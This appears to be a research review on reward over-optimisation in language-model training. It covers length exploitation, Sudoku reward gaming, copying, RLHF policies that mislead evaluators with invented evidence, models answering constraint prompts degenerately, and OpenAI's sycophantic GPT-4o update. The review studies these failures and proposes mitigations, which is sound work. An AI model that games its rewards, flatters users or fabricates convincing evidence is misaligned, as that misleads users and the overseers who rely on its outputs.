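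## Training runs that game human-labelled reward models

Since 2020, researchers have measured how text quality changes as a model is optimised further against a human-labelled reward model. In their experiments, quality improved at first and then declined while the reward kept rising.

### The over-optimisation curve

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model. They varied the KL penalty, so some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences.

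Measuring a detailed curve of this kind takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called its score the *gold* reward. They used this model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised responses against a proxy and measured the true result with the gold model.

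They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and the gold reward followed a different formula for each:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the average gold reward, with the starting policy at zero. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α describes the initial gain per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both must be fitted separately for each method, and they vary with the proxy's size and training data.

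For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 16 responses gives d ≈ 1.35. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt, and returns to zero at d = 5. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), but it probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

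Random error alone can't explain the decline, because if the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, the true reward grows more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from, where its scores are less reliable. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

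A KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would, although the team warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated that retraining the proxy on fresh labels in each of k rounds would raise the final gold reward by β · d · log k, if the distance is split evenly between rounds and α and β stay the same. They didn't test this prediction.

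The simulation leaves out labellers' mistakes, such as overlooking errors in assertive text, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct.

### What newer experiments confirm and revise

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, where the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed, the gain can't exceed

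σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the largest KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit. A developer should therefore increase K only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

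To test the rule, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Either way, the returns diminish quickly, since √log M grows by only about 40% over that range. The trend held when label noise reversed a third of the choices. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policies. They only selected or reweighted existing responses.

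Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes on stories, and they trained smaller judges on its verdicts. The smaller judges then supplied preferences for online DPO, in which the current policy keeps generating new pairs. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned before answering, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the same judge, which had not been trained on the gold model's verdicts, was at 542 at that step.

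So the rise and fall also occurs with recent models. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs poorly predicted which judge would train the best policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, yet judges that answered immediately produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different learned judge, and the result was inconclusive.

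### Longer responses

These curves don't show what the policy is exploiting, which is often length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on reward models from three preference datasets. They grouped responses into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Any remaining gain came from a shift towards longer responses.

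They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on length:

R = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

This reward is highest when a response has exactly L tokens. The win rates below are against the starting model, as judged by simulated annotators based on OpenAI models.

| Source of preferences | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length reward |
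|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (WebGPT) | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| Machine-generated pairs (RLCD) | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On the human-labelled data, almost all of the extra reward came from longer responses. Training with a one-line formula based on length worked about as well as training with each reward model. The simulated annotators may favour longer responses, but that can't be the whole reason. The length-trained WebGPT policy averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Without a KL penalty, the length reward's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetition and led the policy to add description instead.

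Stiennon and colleagues had already measured a milder bias in their reward model. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. But length didn't account for most of their policy's success. After controlling for length, they found that people still preferred the policy's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, down by about 5 points.

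### Accidental patterns and missing examples

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) constructed cases with known flaws in the reward model's training data. Several used Sudoku, because a program can check whether a completed grid is valid. The policy is given the start of a grid and writes the rest, and a classifier trained on labelled grids supplies the reward.

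In one experiment, 500 invalid grids in a set of a million were deliberately mislabelled as valid, and no other grid in the set ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted every one of 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. After training, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. The reward was above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model that imitated the examples labelled valid succeeded 74.7% of the time.

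A reward model can also learn a flawed measure of quality from correct labels. For Chinese-to-English translation, the team trained one on professional annotations of translation errors. The annotators had found no error in 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), so the reward model scored ellipses highly. By the end of the policy's training, more than three quarters of its translations contained one, and BLEU had fallen from 23.1 to at most 21.0. In another training run, the policy overused the word "conduct" instead, as in "conduct the evidence".

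Gaps in the data caused a different failure in summarisation. The reward was a classifier trained on human judgements of whether a summary was faithful to its article. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens, so it had no examples of how to score a shorter one. After training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had at most two tokens. Pang and colleagues note that such a summary may technically be faithful. If so, the reward was accurate but didn't account for whether a summary was informative.

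These experiments used small, specialised models, and the team chose the Sudoku flaws deliberately. The results show that a few hundred bad labels can ruin a policy, but not how often this happens in ordinary preference training.

### Copying that labellers liked

In the summarisation experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the policy exploited the labellers' standards more than any error in the reward model. The researchers collected 60,000 labels, many on the latest policy's output. The resulting policies copied 71% of their sentences whole from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles.

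The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and the team found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model were accurate. A version that had first learned from reference summaries copied much less (6% on Reddit and 30% on news), but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. Copying was therefore partly a reasonable solution to the task as the labellers understood it. The researchers also suspect that some labellers checked mainly for copying because it let them work faster.

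New labels on the latest responses can't correct a fault that the labellers don't see as one, and here they probably reinforced it.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied errors that people miss, unlike copying, which is easy to spot. Their 7-billion-parameter policy answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer. One reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and another on human judgements of arguments about such passages. People then had three minutes to decide whether the policy's answer was right.

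| Reward model learned from | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the change in that column comes from how the policy argued. The trained policies invented or selectively quoted evidence and built consistent arguments for false answers. When the reward model was trained on judgements of arguments, evaluators did worse than chance.

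A three-minute limit makes people easier to mislead. The policy may also have had little chance to become more accurate, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and its base model, Llama 2, normally accepts 4,096. If the team shortened the passages, the policy sometimes lacked the evidence it needed, and in those cases it could raise the reward only by arguing more persuasively.

Computed rewards can have the same effect. For a programming task, Wen, Zhong and colleagues used the two easiest unit tests for each problem as the reward, to imitate the simple tests that people wrote when checking code. Training on these tests raised human approval by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness, and raised the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted by 18.3 points.

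### How these exploits differ from those of computed checks

Two of these studies compared computed and learned rewards directly. In Stiennon's, ROUGE did worse than the reward models at best-of-N selection. When comparing the human-feedback policy's summaries, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. In Singhal's, a length reward matched the learned reward models according to simulated annotators. Neither study checked several constraints programmatically, so the contrasts below are inferences from separate experiments with different models and prompts.

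Developers can foresee some exploits before training. Anyone who reads the code for a word-repetition limit can work out that a one-word response passes. A developer can't read a reward model in the same way to discover that it favours the word "conduct", and the Sudoku classifier's 99.3% accuracy gave no sign that it could be exploited. Other weaknesses of learned rewards are easier to find. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, which a developer could measure before training any policy, and the labelling instructions showed that copying would not be penalised. Developers can still miss an exploit that is foreseeable from a program's code, as the placeholder "<<title>>" shows.

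A faulty reward program can be rewritten without new labels, but that doesn't help against responses like "China". Singhal and colleagues tried several patches for length bias that also needed no new labels. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT response from 230 tokens to 120, but simulated annotators preferred the new policy to the ordinary PPO policy only 45% of the time. Balancing the preference data by length removed the reward model's correlation with length on WebGPT, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, most of the correlation remained after balancing.

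To discourage copying, a program could subtract points for sentences that appear in the source, though this might reduce accuracy. Banning particular words would help less against accidental patterns, because Pang and colleagues expect a policy to learn other patterns. Persuasive errors are the hardest to fix, because more labels from equally hurried people would repeat the same mistakes. A developer needs better judgements, either from people with more time or from fact-checking.

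Whether responses get longer or shorter seems to depend more on what the reward credits than on who supplied the labels. Rewards for completeness push towards longer text, and rewards for avoiding errors push towards shorter text. All three of Singhal's reward models made responses longer, as did the GRM reward model in Li and colleagues' study, but the faithfulness classifier, which learned from human labels, led to two-token summaries. Programmatic checks made responses much shorter in the IFTrain run, but minimum word counts and the medical rubrics made them longer.

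## Evidence from real requests and released models

Real prompts and released models are closer to what users encounter than the artificial prompts and small policies in most training experiments, but they make it harder to tell which reward caused a fault.

### How many real constraints code can check

In *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied constraints that people write without being asked to. They started from a million chatbot conversations, collected mainly on Chatbot Arena, and took the first message of each. They removed coding tasks, toxic messages and messages not in English, then kept the 10% of the remaining messages that a language model was most certain contained constraints. GPT-4o then split each message into separate constraints, which produced 7,523 prompts with 24,731 distinct constraints.

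One example is a request for a 100-word summary that explains computer science to a high school student. Code can count the words but can't judge whether a teenager would follow the explanation. Another is a request for a two-paragraph summary of a film review, with the first paragraph on the plot and the second on reasons to watch or skip the film. Code can confirm that there are two paragraphs, but not that the first is about the plot.

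Lior and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to sort the constraints into eight types. The right-hand column below is an assessment based on their definitions, not one of their results.

| Type | What the user specifies | Can code check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Things the response must contain or leave out | Exact words yes, ideas no |
| Focus or emphasis | Topics that deserve priority | Rarely |
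| Length | Word or character limits | Yes |
| Format and structure | Bullet points, tables, layout | Mostly |
| Style and tone | Formality, register, emotion | No |
| Persona and role | A character or expert to write as | No |
| Quality | Coherence, accuracy, clarity | No |
| Editing | What to change or keep in an existing text | Partly |

The two most common types of constraint are "include or avoid" and "focus or emphasis". Each is more common than either length or format, so length and format together make up less than half of the constraints. Code can check required keywords as well as length and format, which raises the share it can check, but it can't tell whether an answer about a medicine discusses the side effects. That share is therefore probably below half, and may be much lower. In VerIF's training data, where a language model wrote most of the constraints, it is about 22%.

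Code can fully check an even smaller share of whole prompts than of individual constraints. If code could check half of all constraints, and checkable and uncheckable constraints were mixed at random, it could fully check only one in eight prompts with three constraints, which is close to this dataset's average of 3.25.

The conversations behind these estimates date from 2023, and people may write different prompts now. Selecting the prompts with the clearest constraints may also have favoured explicit limits, which code can often check.

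Programmatic checks can still be useful for the constraints they cover. They are most reliable for length and format, and all 14 models that Lior and colleagues tested had particular trouble with length and, to a lesser extent, format. The models did well at emphasising the right topics.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, drew on the same million conversations but wanted constraints that would apply to almost any topic. They excluded content constraints and dropped any constraint on which three judge models often disagreed, such as "Write a creative response." The remaining 1,446 include "All responses must be snarky" and an instruction to write as if talking to a child. Judges can agree on whether a response is snarky, even though it would be hard to write a program to test this.

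A judge model might therefore cover some of what code misses. Canaverde and colleagues tested GPT-oss-120B on responses that other models had deliberately written to meet or break a constraint, and it classified 93.6% correctly. It wrongly rejected 11.5% of the compliant responses and wrongly passed 0.7% of the non-compliant ones. However, deliberate violations are easy to spot, and in tests by Zeng and colleagues, where the violations were not deliberate, judges that assessed all constraints at once missed most of them.

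Benchmarks seem to contain a much larger proportion of checkable constraints than real prompts do. *One Battle After Another* (2025) sorts constraints from earlier benchmarks and related research into 12 groups, and fixed rules can check nine of them. The other three, which concern style, emotion and age, need a judge model. *ComplexIF* (2026) puts code-checkable constraints and the rest in separate parts, so a high score on one can't hide a low score on the other.

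### Frontier models that comply without answering

Yoon and colleagues tested current frontier models on IFBench, where code can check every constraint. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how well the responses answered the requests on a scale from 1 to 10, and averaged their ratings to get a quality score. Models that met more constraints tended to receive lower quality scores.

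All the models received high ratings when given the same requests without the constraints, so their earlier low ratings weren't due to a general inability to answer. Adding the constraints lowered quality most for the models that met the most constraints.

In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation when given only the request, and the judges rated it 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", and the judges rated this reply 2.00. The "No" may be correct, but the reply omits the explanation, even though a full explanation could easily have included five numbers.

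The pattern across models is harder to interpret, because it could arise even if no model gamed anything. Suppose every model's answers score 9 for quality when they ignore the constraint and 7 when they meet it, because the constraint is awkward. A model that complies on 40% of prompts would average 8.2, and one that complies on 80% would average 7.4. The second model would score lower only because it met the constraint more often. A fairer test would compare quality only on prompts where both models comply.

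The instruction to rate depth and creativity may exaggerate the losses, as in the IF-RLVR experiments. Using three judges reduces the influence of any one model's biases, but all three had the same instructions.

Yoon and colleagues point out that models trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following, such as DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, tend to score high on constraints but low on quality. This fits the controlled IF-RLVR runs, but these models differ from their competitors in size, data and much else besides the reward.

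Users who compare models by published scores may not notice the problem. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that ranks models, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score, as do several developers' technical reports. The response "No. 0 1 2 3 4" gets a perfect score by that measure. A developer who trains on similar checks and then relies on this score has no independent measure of whether the answers got worse.

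### Olmo 3 before and after RLVR

Comparing two versions of one model removes many of these differences. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the model versions and data from each stage of Olmo 3's training, which starts with example responses, continues with DPO on preference pairs, and ends with RLVR. Yoon and colleagues compared three DPO versions with the RLVR versions trained from them. In all three pairs, the RLVR version met more IFBench constraints but received lower quality ratings. The DPO version also assigned lower probability to the RLVR version's responses as answers to the request alone.

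Constraint checks were only part of the RLVR stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of prompts, each with its own reward. The "Think" models reason before they answer, and the "Instruct" models answer directly.

| Prompts | Reward | Number, Think | Number, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 1 if the response passes every check, otherwise 0 | 30,186 | 38,000 |
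| Mathematics | 1 if the answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 | 30,186 | 64,000 |
| Code | Results of test cases | 23,110 | 20,000 |
| General chat | A judge model's score from 0 to 1 | 21,387 | 49,950 |

Constraint prompts made up 29% of the Think mixture and 22% of the Instruct mixture. The judge scored only the chat responses, so a one-word response to a constraint prompt could still earn the full reward. Training also used no KL penalty. These choices make it plausible that the models gamed the reward on constraint prompts, but the drop in quality could also come from the mathematics or code training, or from the judge's preferences.

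Ettinger and colleagues' benchmark results provide more evidence about the cause. AlpacaEval here is the version that corrects for length.

| Model | IFBench, DPO → RLVR | AlpacaEval, DPO → RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Think 32B, 750 steps | 34.4 → 47.6 | 78.6 → 74.2 |
| Think 32B, 2,300 steps | 34.4 → 68.1 | 78.6 → 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
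| Instruct 32B | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

The two Think 32B rows come from one training run. As the run continued, the IFBench score rose by another 20.5 points and the AlpacaEval score fell by another 5.1, back to its level before DPO. This pattern would be expected if the constraint reward caused the AlpacaEval decline.

The other models fit that explanation less well. Instruct 32B lost the most on AlpacaEval, 9.9 points, but gained only 3.4 on IFBench. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 23.3 to 57.9 over the same stage, so training on mathematics is at least as plausible a cause. Think 7B gained 13.3 points on IFBench with no loss on AlpacaEval. (Its gain of 1.5 points there is close to the benchmark's usual variation between runs.)

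A separate experiment in *Olmo 3* gives better evidence that constraint checks can lower quality. The team started from a 7-billion-parameter Think model before DPO and trained one policy only on IFEval-style constraints and another on the whole mixture. In the constraint-only run, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. The mixture run reached a similar IFEval score while its AlpacaEval score stayed high. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this difference to the judge's reward for chat, though the mixture also added mathematics and code.

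To find out what lowered quality in the released models, researchers would have to repeat the RLVR stage from the same DPO versions without the constraint prompts. Other groups could do this because the Allen Institute has released the data, code and models, but it would take a lot of computing power.

The comparison also provides little evidence about human preferences, even though it uses DPO. For most of the preference pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For the Instruct models, they added pairs that GPT-4.1 judged.

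### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

According to OpenAI's own account, human feedback also contributed to a failure in a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

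OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

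A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer two points above the honest one. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI has not disclosed the real weights, or how it turned the ratings into a reward.

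Thumbs ratings also differ from the labels in most reward-model experiments. Paid labellers usually follow written instructions to compare responses to someone else's prompt. ChatGPT users rate an answer to their own question, often one about their own plans or opinions, so flattery has more opportunity to influence them. The episode is therefore better evidence about user ratings than about human-labelled reward models in general.

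OpenAI's tests before the launch did not detect the update's sycophancy. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward, so it was likely to share their bias. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for launch measured it.

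Programmatic checks on length or format wouldn't have caught it either, and a checklist could have done so only with an item on flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not blame the user ratings alone. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the fault may have come from combining them. To measure the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update without them and compare the two models. Its account includes no such comparison, and outside researchers can't make one without access to the model and its training data.

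## Experiments that combine computed checks with a quality signal

One-word answers like "China" pass their checks because the reward doesn't measure whether an answer addresses the request. Researchers have tried to add such a measure using a preference reward model, the starting policy's own probabilities, judged content requirements, and a separate check of the user's intent. These additions generally preserved answer quality, but IFBench scores usually rose much less than with checks alone. The designs differ mainly in how many broken constraints a good answer can offset.

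### A pass mark from a preference reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues kept their programmatic checks and added a bonus or a penalty that depends on a reward model:

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V if V ≤ 0

V is the reward from the checks, and S is the score that the public Tülu 3 reward model gives the response. The team set the pass mark at 7 because that was about the model's average score. The table compares the resulting policy with the starting model and with the policy trained on checks alone.

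| Test | Before | Checks only | Checks and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The checks-only policy lost 12.2 points on AlpacaEval, and the combined reward avoided 10.3 of them. But it kept less than half of the IFEval gain and only about a quarter of the IFBench gain. The finished Tülu 3 model, which had only the original, lighter RLVR stage, scores 28.9 on IFBench and 34.5 on AlpacaEval, so the combined-reward policy clearly beats it only on IFEval.

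The combined run lasted 1,100 steps with 8 rollouts per prompt, while the team's standard runs took about 2,000 steps with 16, so the results aren't fully comparable. A longer run might have raised the constraint scores more, but also lowered the AlpacaEval score more.

The four responses to the sky prompt show what the new terms do. Let V be the share of constraints met, and suppose that only response B, "Scatter scatter. Is there anything else?", falls below the pass mark.

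| Rollout | Share met | Quality test | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | pass | 1.75 | +1.07 |
| B | 1.00 | fail | 0.50 | −1.60 |
| C | 0.50 | pass | 1.50 | +0.53 |
| D | 0.25 | pass | 1.25 | 0 |

Training now makes B less likely and A more likely, as most readers would want. But passing the quality test is worth 1.5 points, while meeting each constraint is worth only 0.25. Response D, which passes the test but meets only the word limit, therefore gets a higher reward than B, which meets all four constraints.

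The result depends on the scale of V. For prompts with several constraints, Pyatkin's formula adds up the checks instead of averaging them. At one point per constraint, the rewards would be 4 for A, 3.5 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D. B would have an advantage of about +0.51, so training would still reinforce it. The same bonus can therefore prevent gaming on a prompt with one constraint but not on one with five.

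When V is the share of constraints met, the penalty also gives a poor response that meets one of the four constraints a reward of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, which is lower than the reward for a response that meets none.

Unlike adding S directly, a pass mark gives no extra reward for scores above 7, so training pushes the policy less towards the strange text that a reward model scores highest. But a single mark for all prompts is unreliable. The Bradley-Terry loss trains a reward model only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so nothing ensures that a 7 means the same for a recipe as for a proof. If all responses to a prompt fall on the same side of the mark, the reward model contributes nothing to the comparison between them.

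This design needs preference labels, although in this experiment most came from GPT-4o. OpenAI had earlier used a reward model trained on people's preferences in a similar combination, for safety instead of formatting. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), by Tong Mu and others at the company, describes a total reward of the form

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ

R_helpful comes from the reward model, which learned what people find helpful. Each φ is a language model's estimate of whether the response has a certain feature, such as a short apology or a judgemental tone. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total would rank example responses correctly, which addresses the problem of scale that Pyatkin's fixed bonus does not solve. On a measure that penalises both unsafe answers and needless refusals, this reward reached an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for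 a baseline trained on human feedback. Because its rules cover how a model should refuse, the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for word limits or keywords.

### A range of acceptable likelihood

Yoon and colleagues wanted a quality signal that needs neither a reward model nor a judge. A direct bonus for likelihood had led to long, repetitive answers, so their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), gives the bonus only within a range. Before training, the starting policy writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraints in view and one to the request alone. The starting policy then computes the average log-probability per token of each response, given only the request. These two values, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, are the lower and upper bounds. During training, a rollout with average log-probability ℓ and share of constraints met v receives

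r = v if ℓ < ℓ₀

r = v + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0

r = 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁

A response below the range gets no bonus because it is a less natural answer to the request than what the policy already wrote under the constraints. A response above the range gets no reward at all, even for meeting constraints, because it is more predictable than an ordinary unconstrained answer, which may be a sign of repetition. If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, there is no range, and the reward is v up to ℓ₁ and zero above it.

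CALIF brought constraint satisfaction on IFBench to 34.64 and quality to 4.59, averaged over the five policies that Yoon's team had also trained on checks alone. It achieved about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction that checks alone produced, with no loss of quality. When asked about the Python function that the checks-only policy had explained with the single word "config", the CALIF policy wrote three sentences and still passed the check. On prompts where the starting policy had failed the check and the trained one passed, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 with checks alone. This comparison is slightly biased in CALIF's favour because CALIF turned fewer failures into passes, and those may have been the prompts where a good answer could easily meet the constraint.

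The gains extended to FollowBench, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench. Of 45 scores on these benchmarks, CALIF raised 40 above the starting policies' level, while training on checks alone raised 14. CALIF scored higher than checks alone on 41, and the other four were all format scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also compared IFBench responses from the CALIF policy and the checks-only policy, with each pair presented in both orders. It chose CALIF's response in 1,065 of 1,500 cases and the checks-only response in 222, and the rest were ties. The study used no human raters.

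To test whether both bounds matter, Yoon's team removed each in turn from the Qwen3-1.7B run. They also replaced the two single reference responses with averages over eight responses of each kind, and used the averages' confidence intervals to set a narrower and a wider range.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
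| Checks only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF, no lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF, no upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF, narrower range | 28.7 | 4.04 | −1.47 | 582 |
| CALIF, wider range | 30.7 | 4.00 | −1.36 | 511 |

Without the lower bound, the policy gamed the checks as badly as if it had no quality signal. Without the upper bound, its responses grew longer and more predictable, and quality fell by half a point. Moving the bounds slightly made little difference, so the method doesn't seem to depend on choosing one particular pair of reference responses.

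The reason such a small bonus works is less obvious. On the sky prompt, if A, C and D fall within the range and B falls far below it, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 0.85, 1.00, 0.60 and 0.35. B still ranks first, with an advantage of +1.21 against +0.61 for A. A would rank first only if the bonus exceeded 0.25, the value of one constraint. Yet Yoon's team tried bonuses from 0.001 to 1.0, and quality stayed near its starting level with all of them.

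GRPO's scaling probably explains this. As with the direct likelihood bonus, even a tiny bonus determines the advantages when every rollout in a group meets the same constraints. The policy may therefore learn to stay in the range on prompts where the checks are tied, and keep doing so on prompts where a one-word answer would score highest. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the protection should be weaker on training sets where ties are rare.

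Yoon's team tried seven KL penalty settings as a substitute for CALIF. The strongest penalty matched CALIF's quality on Qwen3-1.7B, but its constraint satisfaction was almost six points lower. CALIF also preserved most of the quality without a KL penalty. CALIF's range depends only on how natural the response is as an answer to the request, which leaves more room for the changes needed to obey a constraint.

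For a comparison with judges, the team gave the same bonus of 0.1 to responses that a judge model scored above its own average. These are the IFBench results:

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B, satisfaction | Tülu 3 8B, quality | Qwen3-4B thinking, satisfaction | Qwen3-4B thinking, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood range | 29.8 | 5.23 | 43.3 | 4.95 |
| Starting policy as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 | 39.3 | 5.23 |
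| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 26.9 | 5.43 | 41.0 | 5.32 |

The larger judge produced the best quality ratings for both policies, and CALIF produced the best constraint satisfaction. The judges had an advantage on quality because they scored rollouts with the same prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol later used for the evaluation. Across all the benchmarks, CALIF scored highest on 10 of 11 measures for the Tülu model and 7 of 11 for the Qwen model. It also needs far less compute. Besides the two reference responses per prompt, it takes at most one extra pass of the starting policy over each rollout, and that policy is already in memory for the KL penalty.

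The method assumes that the starting policy answers well. The bonus can't correct a fluent factual error such as "The sky looks blue because water scatters blue light", which is probably within the range. An unusually good answer may have a low probability under a 1.7-billion-parameter model and miss the bonus. The upper bound is also strict. If a constraint barely affects the wording, a rollout has about an even chance of being more probable than the single unconstrained response that sets the bound, in which case it receives no bonus. But removing the bound raised constraint satisfaction by only 1.9 points, so this strictness accounts for little of the gap between CALIF and checks alone.

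### Content requirements inside the reward

Pyatkin's and Yoon's designs add a general quality signal to a reward for meeting constraints. Goldstein and colleagues instead turned the request into a list of requirements. In LIFT-Train, their set of about 34,000 training prompts, the policy has to write a document on a Wikipedia topic, usually following an outline. Most prompts include requirements for individual sections. For example, in a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must discuss the championships' importance to the sport, trace them back to the first official tournament, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German.

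Code checks the last two of these requirements and a judge model the first two. The reward for prompts with an outline is

r = 0.1 · (share of outline checks passed) + 0.9 · (share of all other checks passed)

A response that met every formatting constraint without drafting a meaningful document could still earn a substantial reward, although Goldstein's team claims it would earn almost nothing. The 90% covers keywords, language and capitals as well as content. If half of the other checks are programs, as in the hockey section, a document with the right headings and three mentions of "tournament" in empty German prose could earn 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. Real content adds another 0.45, which is enough to favour a proper document whenever the policy can write one that also passes the programs.

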